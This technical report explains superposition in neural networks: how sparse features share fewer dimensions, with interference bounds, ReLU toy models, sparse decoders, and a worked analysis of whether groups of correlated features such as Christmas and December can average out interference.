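# Superposition as compression: can groups of related features average out interference?

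## Features, neurons and interference

In neural networks, superposition means that a layer represents more properties of an input than it has dimensions. A layer is one stage of a network's computation. Its output for a given input is a list of numbers, called activations, and the length of that list is the layer's width, written m. A language model has to represent many properties of a text, from its language to the people who appear in it, and a layer of a few thousand numbers has too few to give each property its own. The properties can share the numbers, but each is then harder to read back because the others affect the reading, which is called interference. Related properties carry some of the same information. For example, a text that mentions Christmas often mentions December too. A network might in principle use this redundancy to offset some of the interference. This report considers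 whether that works and whether trained networks do it.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, with a value that is zero when the property is absent. The running example is "mentions Christmas". Nanda (2023), in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, lists others: that a text is Python code, that it is a Bible verse, or that a token (a word or piece of a word that a language model processes as one unit) is the last one in "Eiffel Tower". The definition is somewhat imprecise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three versions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They had the third in mind when writing, partly because a network may well represent something useful that nobody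 has named yet.

Each feature has a feature direction, the vector that it adds to the activations when it is active. On a sentence that mentions both December and Christmas, the activations contain the December vector and the Christmas vector, each scaled by the value of its feature. With d features in all, the activations h are

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + … (d terms)

where fᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ its direction. Most of the terms are zero on any one input, since a sentence about Christmas is rarely also Python code and a Bible verse. This is sparsity: the number of active features, k, is much smaller than d. The claim that real activations have roughly this additive form goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. It is an empirical claim, and a fairly well supported one. The feature values may be complicated functions of the text, and only the step from values to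 activations has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues also give a reason to expect it: most of a network's arithmetic consists of linear operations, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if that feature has a direction.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is one coordinate of the activations at a point in the network where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Neurons often do not correspond to single features, even though the function's separate action on each coordinate gives some reason to expect that they would. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic.

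Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition, as an example with two features and two neurons shows. If the first feature has the direction (1, 0) and the second (0, 1), each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so their overlap, the inner product of the two unit-length vectors, is still zero. Projecting the activations on (0.71, 0.71) therefore returns the first feature exactly, whatever the value of the second. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to explain why a definition of superposition has to refer to feature directions rather than neurons.

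Training can also favour a polysemantic neuron for reasons unrelated to overlap. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with one neuron that either fires or does not, and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which determines a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts the next word perfectly when that feature occurs and guesses among three words otherwise, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always guesses between two words and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so the less interpretable neuron gives better predictions.

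Superposition implies polysemanticity, but not the reverse. When a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that examining one neuron can show that it is polysemantic, but conclusively showing superposition requires identifying more features than there are neurons.

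In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) define superposition by two conditions. Every feature in the set must have nonzero overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder (a function from activations back to feature values) must recover every feature to within a chosen tolerance. They measure recovery by R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the feature's mean. Without the second condition, any set of overlapping vectors would qualify, even one from which no decoder could recover anything. A set with fewer features than dimensions can satisfy both conditions, but the case of interest is when the number of features, d, exceeds the number of dimensions, m. Overlap is then unavoidable, because a space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at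 right angles to one another. Nanda gives the example of a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 768, which almost has to represent more features than it has dimensions just to encode the current token.

### Signal and interference in a readout

Later parts of a network need the value of a feature, and the simplest way to get it is to project the activations on some direction vᵢ. The result is the feature's readout. Substituting the sum above for h splits it in two:

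vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ) fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (vᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ

The first term is the signal. The second is the interference, to which every other active feature contributes. Suppose the readout direction for Christmas is its own feature direction, "is in French" overlaps with it by 0.2, and "mentions a bridge" overlaps with it by −0.1. On a French text about a bridge at Christmas, with all three values equal to 1, the readout is 1 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. On a French text about a bridge in July, the readout is 0.1, although the true value of the Christmas feature is 0. The signal-to-interference ratio is the size of the signal divided by the standard deviation of the interference over inputs. Sparsity affects the interference because inactive features contribute nothing to it, however much their directions overlap with the readout direction.

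The meaning of "interference" varies between papers. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), it means the overlap of the directions themselves, a usage the paper traces to Elhage and colleagues. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from a structural kind that arises because the concepts are related. For related features, it is useful to distinguish overlap from interference because the same overlap can do little harm or severe harm, depending on which features are active together.

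To study all this with known features, Elhage and colleagues built a very small network, the ReLU autoencoder. Its inputs are synthetic lists of d feature values. Each value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions, compresses the list into m activations, and the transpose of the same matrix reads the features back out. The readout is therefore "tied": every feature's readout direction is its own feature direction. The network then adds a bias b to each readout and applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

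f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared difference between f and its reconstruction f̂, with more weight on some features than on others.

Without the ReLU, superposition gives no net benefit in this setting. The linear version's loss falls with each further feature represented, but includes a penalty proportional to the squared overlaps between feature directions. The best solution keeps the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest. With the ReLU, negative interference on an absent feature adds nothing to the loss. If only feature j is active and its direction overlaps negatively with that of feature i, the readout of i is negative, and the ReLU correctly turns it into zero. A negative bias can remove small positive interference in the same way. With a bias of −0.2, an absent feature with a readout of 0.2 drops to zero. But the bias also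 lowers the readout of features that are present, so a true value of 1 comes back as 0.8. Longer feature vectors can correct this at one value of the feature but not at every value.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case stores two features, f₁ and f₂, in a single number h. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so there are four possible inputs. The features have directions +1 and −1, which gives h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h).

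| Active features | Probability | h | Decoder output | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| First only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Both | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The decoder fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and the result is indistinguishable from an empty input. The expected error is 2p². Storing the first feature exactly and treating the second as always zero gives an expected error of p. Sharing the dimension is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 it cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. Shi and colleagues, who work through this example, note that the comparison slightly favors superposition, since one could guess the mean of the dropped feature instead of zero. That reduces the error from dropping it to p(1 − p) and lowers the threshold for the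 ReLU decoder to one third, so sharing is still better for rare features.

A linear decoder does far worse with the same stored number. Its best estimate of the first feature is p + h/2. For rare features, this gives about one half instead of 1 when only the first feature is active, and about minus one half instead of 0 when only the second is active. The two features contribute equally to the variance of h, so the estimate accounts for half of the variance of each (R² = ½). Greater sparsity does not help, because it makes signal and interference rarer in the same proportion. With the ReLU decoder, R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.99 at p = 0.01. A poor score from a linear probe (a linear classifier or regression trained on activations) is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

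The rows of the table also illustrate two kinds of interference that Gurnee and colleagues distinguish. Alternating interference occurs when a feature is inactive but an overlapping one is active, and the network has to avoid mistaking the second for the first. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are active, and the network has to register each at its proper strength. If two features have an overlap of +0.3, the readout of the first is 0.3 when only the second is active, 1 when only the first is active, and 1.3 when both are. A simple threshold can separate 0.3 from 1. Gurnee and colleagues argue that it is much harder for common nonlinear functions to treat 1 and 1.3 as the same value while keeping both distinct from 0.3.

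If features are independent and each is active with probability p, the probability of alternating interference falls in proportion to p as features become rarer, and so does the benefit of representing a feature. The probability of simultaneous interference falls faster, in proportion to p². Elhage and colleagues had observed more superposition as features became rarer, and Gurnee and colleagues infer that simultaneous interference mostly determines how much superposition occurs.

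Related features can interfere more often than independent ones because they are active together more often. If two features are each active on 1% of inputs and are independent, they coincide on 0.01% of inputs. If they always occur together, they coincide on 1%, a hundred times as often, and the +1 and −1 code would erase both features every time. Opposite directions suit features that exclude each other, but features that occur together may be better represented by directions that overlap positively. Prieto and colleagues report cases in which such overlap between correlated features improves their reconstruction.

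### Estimating the features of a trained network

In these toy examples the directions are known. In a trained language model they have to be estimated, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The name invites confusion with the ReLU autoencoder above, which squeezes many known features into few dimensions. An SAE goes the other way and rewrites a layer's activations x as a sparse sum of a larger number of learned directions:

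x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Bricken and colleagues compute the values fᵢ(x) from the activations using a linear map followed by a ReLU. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the values (an L1 penalty), which favours reconstructing an input from a few active directions rather than many. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation samples from a 512-neuron layer and focused on a run with 4,096 learned features, though their largest had 131,072.

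The researcher thus chooses the number of learned features, and the learned directions are estimates of the network's own. Standard evaluations can overstate the quality of these estimates. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several such evaluations. Any measurement of overlap between related features in a language model is subject to the same uncertainty.

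### What averaging can mean

One meaning of "averaging out interference" is combining many neurons that carry the same feature. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer of a language model that all responded to the phrase "social security". Each also responded to many unrelated phrases, which differed from neuron to neuron. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed. The redundancy in this example is among neurons that carry a single feature.

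Errors can also cancel over many inputs. The same researchers averaged activations over all of a document's tokens before training a classifier to identify its language. A feature such as "is in French" persists through the document, while much of the interference changes from token to token, so averaging strengthens the feature relative to the interference. Averaging doesn't help a network that must read a feature correctly at a single token.

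December, Christmas, snow and presents are distinct features, each with its own value, and a text can have any of them without the rest. But they tend to be active together, and each is evidence for the others. The question is whether a network can combine such features on a single input, or arrange their directions, so that the signal for the group or for one of its members grows faster than the interference.

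## How sparse features fit into fewer dimensions

A layer with 1,000 dimensions can represent 100,000 features if only a few dozen are active on any one input and the network can tolerate some errors. This is possible because a high-dimensional space has room for far more nearly orthogonal directions than orthogonal ones, and because only the few active features interfere with a readout. For a fixed limit on overlap, the number of nearly orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Interference is easiest to calculate when features are independent, which would mean that a text mentioning December is no more likely than any other to mention Christmas. Real features are not independent, but the independent case is the baseline for judging any gain from related ones.

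### The smallest possible overlaps

When features outnumber dimensions, the total squared overlap of their directions has an exact minimum. Let the columns of W be d feature directions of length 1. Entry (i, j) of the matrix WᵀW is the overlap wᵢ·wⱼ, and the diagonal entries are all 1. The eigenvalues of this matrix are never negative, and they add up to d, the sum of the diagonal. At most m of them differ from zero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. The squares of all the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues. That total is smallest when m eigenvalues share the sum d equally, which gives m(d/m)² = d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves

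Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m

Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, reach this minimum. Each overlap is −½, so each of the six ordered pairs contributes ¼, and the total is 1.5, which equals 3(3 − 2)/2.

There are d(d − 1) ordered pairs, so the mean squared overlap is at least (d − m)/(m(d − 1)). The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the root mean square, which gives the Welch bound:

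max |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((d − m)/(m(d − 1)))

For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the bound is 0.0315.

Random directions come very close to this minimum. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along a given direction, that direction's overlap with a random direction is the random direction's first coordinate. The squares of the m coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each has a mean of 1/m. The typical overlap (the root mean square) is then 1/√m, or 0.0316 for m = 1,000, which is half a percent above the minimum. If all feature directions have length 1 and serve as their own readout directions, a better arrangement can hardly reduce the typical interference between independent features. A larger improvement has to come from the decoder or from the statistics of the data.

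### Forty active features in 1,000 dimensions

Suppose 40 of the 100,000 features are active, each with a value of 1. The readout of an absent feature is the sum of its overlaps with those 40. Overlaps are negative as often as positive, so they partly cancel. When the sum is squared, the products of different overlaps average to zero, leaving only the 40 squares, each with a mean of 1/1,000. The variance of the interference is therefore k/m = 0.04, and its standard deviation is √(k/m) = 0.2, so quadrupling the number of active features only doubles the typical interference. If all 40 overlaps had the typical size and the same sign, the readout would be off by 1.26.

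An active feature has a signal of 1, so the signal-to-interference ratio is 5. This would be ample for a single feature, but 99,960 others are absent, and each can produce a false positive. A threshold at 0.5 lies 2.5 standard deviations above zero. A normally distributed variable exceeds that level 0.62% of the time, which gives about 620 false positives alongside the 40 active features. Each active feature receives interference from only 39 others, and misses are much rarer, at one active feature in every four or five inputs. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduces the false positives to about 3 but increases the misses to about 6 per input.

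These figures assume random directions, active features chosen independently of those directions, and normally distributed interference. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) tested the normal approximation in simulations with up to 4,096 features, 512 dimensions and 24 active features, with 40,000 trials per setting. The approximation came closer to the measured failure rate as failures became rarer. The example is larger than any of these simulations, but the approximation should improve with size.

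The assumption of equal values matters more. A feature with a value of 0.3 would have a readout of 0.3 ± 0.2, and a threshold at 0.5 would usually miss it. The number of active features also varies in practice. If each feature is active independently with a probability of 0.04%, the number has a standard deviation of about 6. With 46 active features there are about 990 false positives, and with 34 there are about 330.

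The layer has enough room for the information despite the false positives. There are about 2⁵⁰⁵ ways to choose 40 features out of 100,000, so specifying which features are active takes about 505 bits, or half a bit per dimension. The layer could carry 1,000 bits even if each of its 1,000 activations had only two distinguishable values. The difficulty is reading the information out with one projection per feature.

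Without the threshold, the projections would be almost useless as estimates. Shi and colleagues show that for independent features with equal variance, the total squared error of any linear readout is at least d − m times the variance of one feature. The average R² therefore cannot exceed m/d, which is ½ for the two features stored in one dimension and 1% here. A feature that is active on 0.04% of inputs has a variance of about 0.0004, while the interference has a variance of 0.04. A linear estimate includes this interference on every input, including the 99.96% on which the feature is absent. A threshold removes most of the interference on those inputs and still detects nearly all active features.

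### Typical and worst-case interference

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which describes how well projections into fewer dimensions preserve distances, gives a rough estimate of √(8 ln d / m) for the overlap between two feature directions. In the example, this is 0.30, almost ten times the typical overlap of 0.03. With that much overlap, 40 active features would produce interference of about 1.9, nearly twice the signal, and the layer could support only about 11 active features at a time.

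The estimate is wrong because it treats an upper limit on the overlap between every pair as the size of a typical overlap. There are five billion pairs among 100,000 directions, and if the directions are random, the largest overlap is about 0.2. The formula includes a logarithm because it requires every pair to stay within the limit. Interference on an ordinary input depends on the root mean square overlap, which doesn't involve a logarithm.

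A logarithm does return if every readout has to be correct, because each of the 100,000 absent features is another opportunity for a false positive. For random directions and a fixed set of k active features with values of at most 1, Vompa proves that all readout errors stay below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ if, in the absence of other noise,

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ)

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this requires about 5,400 dimensions, or about 4,300 under the normal approximation. A layer four or five times as wide as the one in the example could therefore read nearly every input without a mistake, while still holding about 20 features per dimension.

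A guarantee for every possible input is much harder to achieve. Someone who knows the directions can pick an absent feature and activate the 40 other features that overlap with it most. In the example, these overlaps are all positive and average about 0.11, so together they push the absent feature's readout to about 4.6. A random choice of 40 features would almost never produce this set, since there are about 2⁵⁰⁵ possible sets, but a worst-case guarantee has to cover it.

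In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) determined the width that such a guarantee requires when a single linear map reads out all features. A width proportional to k² ln d is enough. If no overlap exceeds ε/k, then k active features cannot cause an error above ε, whatever their signs. Random directions achieve overlaps that small once m is about 4k² ln(d)/ε². The k² factor appears because the argument assumes that overlaps never cancel.

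The same paper also proves that hardly any improvement is possible, because the width must grow at least as fast as (k²/ln k) ln(d/k). If the layer is too narrow, every sufficiently large set of features contains a pair in which one feature's readout direction overlaps with the other feature's direction by more than ε/k. A theorem about graphs then implies that some feature's readout direction has overlaps of this size with at least 2k other features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, and an input that activates exactly k features whose overlaps share a sign produces an error above ε.

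Neither result is very informative about the example. At ε = 0.5, the random construction would need about 295,000 dimensions, more than the 100,000 needed to give each feature its own. The lower bound applies only if ε exceeds √5·k^(3/2)/√d, which is 1.8 in the example. An error that large would make it impossible to tell 0 from 1. Garg and colleagues consider the condition unimportant because they are mainly interested in k on the order of log d. For k = 40 and ε = 0.5, the lower bound would apply only above about 1.3 million features.

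The worst-case analysis also shows that overlapping feature directions need not interfere when features have separate readout directions. Garg and colleagues construct features whose directions are nearly parallel, yet a linear map recovers all of them. They add the same long vector to every feature direction and choose readout directions nearly orthogonal to that vector. This requires long vectors, because if feature and readout vectors have lengths close to 1 and the error is small, the feature directions must be nearly orthogonal.

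### What a better decoder uses

Thresholding tests each feature's readout separately, so it cannot use the fact that the same 40 active features cause all 620 false positives in the example. A sparse decoder searches for a small set of features that together explain the activations.

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from a small number of linear measurements, provides such decoders. The best known, basis pursuit, considers all lists of feature values f′ that satisfy Wf′ = h and selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, it recovers every k-sparse list exactly from a width proportional to k ln(d/k), so the required width depends linearly on k instead of quadratically.

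This is possible because two different sparse explanations rarely produce the same activations. If two lists with 40 active features each gave the same h, their difference would have at most 80 nonzero values, and W would map it to zero. Eighty random directions in 1,000 dimensions are linearly independent, so this can't happen and the sparse explanation is unique. Finding it efficiently requires a stronger condition called the restricted isometry property, which says that W must approximately preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse vector. Random directions have this property with high probability once the layer is wide enough.

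Even when directions are well spread out, a decoder may not be able to recover the features. The three directions in the plane are as far apart as possible, but they add up to zero. Shi and colleagues point out that an input with all three features equally active therefore gives the same activations as an input with no active features, so no decoder can distinguish the two.

Matching pursuit is a greedy alternative that makes the use of sparsity easier to see. It selects the feature with the largest readout, subtracts that feature's contribution from the activations, and repeats on what is left. In the example, the largest readout among the 40 active features is typically about 1.4, while the largest among the absent ones is about 0.9, so the first choice is almost certainly correct. Subtracting the feature also removes its interference from all other readouts, which makes the next choice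 easier. A wrong choice adds an error to every later step.

| Decoder | Requirement | Approximate width, up to constants | With k = 40 and d = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Error below ε on every sparse input | k² ln d | About 295,000 by the random construction, for ε = 0.5 |
| Linear map and threshold | No mistake on 99% of random inputs | k ln d | About 4,300 |
| Sparse optimisation | Exact recovery of every sparse input | k ln(d/k) | 313 times a constant |

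The first two rows use the same projections and differ mainly in what counts as success. The quadratic result therefore does not imply that a network needs k² dimensions to work well on ordinary text.

A network cannot carry out the procedure in the third row with just one more layer. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear map does not change the nearly quadratic scaling, because a function that never decreases cannot separate readouts that a threshold does not already separate. Several layers could refine an estimate step by step, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can implement iterative sparse decoding. It is unknown whether trained models do this, and Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

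Some evidence suggests that iterative decoding can help researchers read a model's activations. Vompa trained sparse autoencoders with different encoders on one layer of Qwen3-4B, a language model, and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when reconstructions replaced the original activations. The increase was 0.100 with an ordinary one-step encoder and 0.041 with 32 steps of matching pursuit. However, the increase was 0.132 with 16 steps of another iterative method, which adjusts all feature values together and used about as much computation as matching pursuit. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very large feature values in the language model, which a greedy method like matching pursuit can subtract before fitting smaller ones.

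### What trained toy models do with independent features

Training determines which features a network represents and which directions represent them. Elhage and colleagues used the ReLU autoencoder to study how both depend on sparsity. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a model trained on dense features represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

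The change from one solution to another can be abrupt. For two features in one dimension, Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature, and trained ten models at each setting. The second feature was either absent, stored opposite the first, or alone in the dimension. They calculated the loss for each arrangement and found that the losses change smoothly, but the best arrangement switches abruptly where they cross. They call this a phase change. A pentagon of five features behaves similarly. As one feature becomes rarer, the others move towards it. When it reaches about 2.5 times the sparsity of the rest, the best solution becomes two opposite pairs without the rare feature.

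Feature capacity measures how much of a dimension each feature receives:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum includes j = i, so a feature orthogonal to all others has a capacity of 1. Two features in opposite directions have ½ each, three in a triangle have ⅔ each, and five in a pentagon have ⅖ each. The capacities of all features add up to at most m. Elhage and colleagues, who call the same quantity feature dimensionality, trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The capacities clustered at these fractions because the models divided the space into small groups of features at right angles to one another. The researchers suspected that this geometry was partly peculiar to the toy model. For the random directions in the example, each feature has a capacity of about 1/101, and the total is 990 out of a maximum of 1,000.

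Capacity describes the geometry and helps explain when sharing dimensions is worthwhile, but it does not guarantee that a decoder can recover anything. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), whose results Shi and colleagues review, analysed a toy model with a quadratic loss and independent features. In this model, whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, which is the mean fourth power of a feature's deviations from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. If the kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution, features of intermediate importance receive a fraction of a dimension. Otherwise, each feature receives a full dimension or nothing. For a feature that is either 0 or 1, the kurtosis exceeds 3 when the feature is active on fewer than about 21% of inputs, and at 1% it is 98. The features are arranged differently than in the ReLU model, because the arrangement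 depends on the loss as well as the data, and the quadratic loss can favour one large block of overlapping features over many small groups.

Small groups are also a poor guide to layers with thousands of features. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the ReLU autoencoder on 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average, and varied the width. Although all features were equally important and equally frequent, narrow models represented some with vectors of similar length and left the others with vectors close to zero. Wider models represented more features, until at a critical width they represented all of them. At every width, the models represented more features than they had dimensions, so superposition was present both below and above the critical width.

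A narrow model leaves features out because each one it represents adds interference to the others. Dropping a feature adds the same error at any width, but the error from representing it falls as the layer becomes wider. The two errors are comparable at a width of about k ln(d/k), where k is now the mean number of active features, and this scaling held in the trained models. The same trade-off appears in the example with 1,000 dimensions, where a decoder that ignores all features makes 40 mistakes per input. A decoder with a threshold of 0.5 makes over 600, but one with a threshold of 0.8 makes only about 9, so at this width representing all 100,000 features is better than representing none.

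The loss also behaves differently on the two sides of the transition. Well below the critical width, most of it comes from features that the model leaves out, so it grows in proportion to k and depends only weakly on the width. Well above it, Guo and colleagues derive a mean squared error per feature of about

2σ²k² ln(d/k) / (md)

where σ² is the variance of the values of active features. The square has a simple explanation. To keep absent features at zero, the model needs a negative bias large enough to cover most of the interference, and the square of that bias is proportional to k/m. The bias distorts the values of k active features, which contributes another factor of k. Longer feature vectors correct this at only one value, which fits the factor σ² in the formula.

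These models also support using random directions as a baseline. Guo and colleagues assumed that the mean squared overlap of the represented features was the minimum given by the Welch bound and that the interference was normally distributed. With these assumptions, they predicted the loss and the number of represented features well. When some features were more frequent than others, the frequent ones took up more space and the loss fell, but representing every feature required a wider layer. The features were still independent in all these models.

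### In what sense this is lossy compression

Superposition is a form of lossy compression because a layer stores approximate values for many features instead of exact values for a few. In the toy models, training minimises the expected error, so the errors tend to fall on features that matter little and on combinations of features that rarely occur.

Superposition resembles file compression up to a point. A compression program is designed to use as few bits as possible, and the program that opens the file can run any computation needed to restore it. In a layer, the number of bits is rarely the limiting factor, as the 505 bits in the example illustrate. With unlimited precision, a single activation could in principle encode every feature value, but a later layer could not extract those values with a projection and a ReLU. The later layer also has to work directly with the compressed form,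 because the network never restores the full list of features.

A file can also grow when its contents are unusually complicated, but a layer has the same width for every input. So when a text has twice as many active features as usual, the standard deviation of the interference rises by about 40%.

Finally, file compression depends on redundancy. A program can shorten English text because some letters and words make others more likely. Independent features have no such relations. Their only regularity is that most are absent, which the figure of 505 bits already reflects. If features tend to occur in groups, many of the 2⁵⁰⁵ possible sets become very unlikely, and a decoder that uses this structure can work with less information about each feature.

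## What a group of features can average out

Suppose ten features tend to be active on the same texts: Christmas, December, snow, presents and six others. A network can detect whether a text is about Christmas by averaging the readouts of all ten, so that errors that differ between readouts partly cancel. It can also give the ten features overlapping directions, so that each active feature raises the readouts of the others, an effect called coherent addition. The two effects conflict, because overlapping directions pick up similar interference from the rest of the text, and averaging cannot remove an error that all ten readouts share.

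A simple model shows how large both effects are. It extends the earlier example, in which 40 active features with random directions share 1,000 dimensions. The calculation is not a published result, but its main steps have counterparts in neuroscience and compressed sensing.

### Ten features that are always active together

Let K features have directions of length 1, and let every pair of them have the same overlap c. (The capital K is the size of the group; k remains the number of active features.) All K members are active with a value of 1, and so are L features outside the group, whose directions are random. Projecting the activations on the direction of member i gives

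wᵢ·h = 1 + (K − 1)c + nᵢ

The 1 comes from the member itself, (K − 1)c from the other members, and nᵢ from the outside features. The first two terms are the signal, S = 1 + (K − 1)c. The other members' contribution would be interference under the earlier definition, and Prieto and colleagues call it constructive interference. It counts as signal here because the other members are active whenever member i is, so their contribution always points to the right answer.

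The interference nᵢ is a sum of L overlaps with random directions, so its variance is L/m, as before. The interference on two members is correlated because it comes from the same outside features. For one outside feature with random direction u, the mean of (wᵢ·u)(wⱼ·u) is (wᵢ·wⱼ)/m, or c/m, because the coordinates of u are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1/m. Summing over the L outside features gives a covariance of cL/m, and dividing by the variance L/m gives a correlation of c.

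The average of the K readouts has the same signal S. Its interference has the variance

(L/m) · [1/K + (1 − 1/K)c]

For orthogonal members, the bracket is 1/K, the usual reward for averaging K independent errors. For parallel members it is 1. With K = 10, m = 1,000 and L = 40, the results are:

| Overlap c | Signal | Interference on one readout | Ratio for one readout | Interference on the average | Ratio for the average |
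|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.063 | 15.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 0.20 | 18.5 | 0.122 | 30.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.20 | 50 | 0.20 | 50 |

With orthogonal members, the whole gain comes from averaging, which improves the signal-to-interference ratio by a factor of √10, or 3.2. With an overlap of 0.3, coherent addition already raises the ratio of a single readout to 18.5, and averaging improves it by a factor of only 1.6. With parallel members, all ten readouts are identical, so averaging doesn't improve the ratio.

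The bracket in the formula equals S/K, so ten readouts are equivalent to K/S independent ones: 10 at an overlap of 0, 2.7 at 0.3, and 1 at an overlap of 1. At an overlap of 0.3, even a very large group is equivalent to at most 1/c, or 3.3, independent readouts. The ratio itself still rises with group size because the signal keeps growing.

A network can average ten readouts without computing each one, because the average of ten projections is a single projection onto the mean of the ten directions. A neuron in the next layer can use that mean direction as its input weights. No other linear readout does better in this model. Interference from random directions is equally strong in every direction, so the best readout points along the vector that the group adds to the activations. That vector is the sum of the members' directions, which points the same way as their mean.

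Negative overlap makes the averaged readout worse. At c = −0.05, the errors of the ten readouts cancel more than independent errors would, but the signal drops to 0.55 and the ratio for the average drops to 11.7. At c = −1/9, the lowest value possible for ten directions, the directions add up to zero, so the averaged readout is zero, as with the three features at 120 degrees in a plane.

### What the longer vector costs

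The groups in the table add vectors of very different lengths to the activations. The length for a whole group is √(KS), which is 3.2 for orthogonal members, 6.1 at an overlap of 0.3 and 10 for parallel members. Each outside feature adds a vector of length 1. The ratio for the averaged readout is the length of the group's vector divided by √(L/m), so the length accounts for all of the gain. If the members shrink until the whole group adds a vector of length 1, the ratio is √(m/L), or 5, whatever K and c are, which is the same as for a single feature outside any group.

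A longer group vector also adds more interference to the readouts of other features. A single active feature adds interference with a standard deviation of 0.03 to the readout of an unrelated feature. The group adds 0.10 if its members are orthogonal, 0.19 if they overlap by 0.3, and 0.32 if they are parallel, which is more than all 40 outside features add together. Many language models rescale a layer's activations to a standard length before the next layer uses them. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio of signal to interference, because it divides both by the same number, but a longer group vector leaves less of the standard length for the other features.

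Even when the group vector's length is fixed, overlap matters if the network reads each feature only along that feature's own direction, as the ReLU autoencoder does. At length 1, the ratio for one member's readout is 1.6 if the members are orthogonal, 3.0 if their overlap is 0.3, and 5 if they are parallel. Overlap thus lets every member's own readout pick up the group's signal, which would require a readout along the mean direction if the members were orthogonal.

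Overlapping directions do have the advantage of needing smaller weights. Ten orthogonal directions of length 1 add up to a group vector of length 3.2, and their squared lengths total 10. Ten parallel directions of length 0.32 add up to a group vector of the same length, but their squared lengths total only 1. In the parallel case, each member's readout receives 0.1 from the member itself and 0.9 from the other nine, which gives the correct value of 1. The interference falls to 0.063 because the readout direction is also shorter. The ratio of signal to interference is therefore 15.8, the same as for the average over orthogonal members.

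Prieto and colleagues show more generally that if the feature values vary in at most m independent ways, a linear autoencoder can reconstruct all d features with squared weights that total m. Filtering interference with a ReLU requires each feature's vector to have about unit length, so the squared weights total about d. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, can therefore favour overlap between correlated features even when overlap does not improve the best available ratio.

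### When the interfering features form groups too

If features about Christmas come in a group, features about railways or cooking presumably do as well. Suppose the 40 outside features consist of four groups of ten, each with the same internal overlap c, and the directions of different groups are random relative to one another. Each outside group then adds a vector of length √(KS), so its interference adds coherently in the same way as the signal does. Along the Christmas group's mean direction, the interference from L/K such groups has a standard deviation of √(LS/m). The Christmas group's own vector has a length of √(KS), and dividing one by the other gives

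√(mK/L)

This no longer depends on the overlap.

| Comparison | c = 0 | c = 0.3 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group vector of length 1, one readout | 1.6 | 3.0 | 5 |
| Group vector of length 1, average | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Grouped outside features, one readout | 5 | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Grouped outside features, average | 15.8 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

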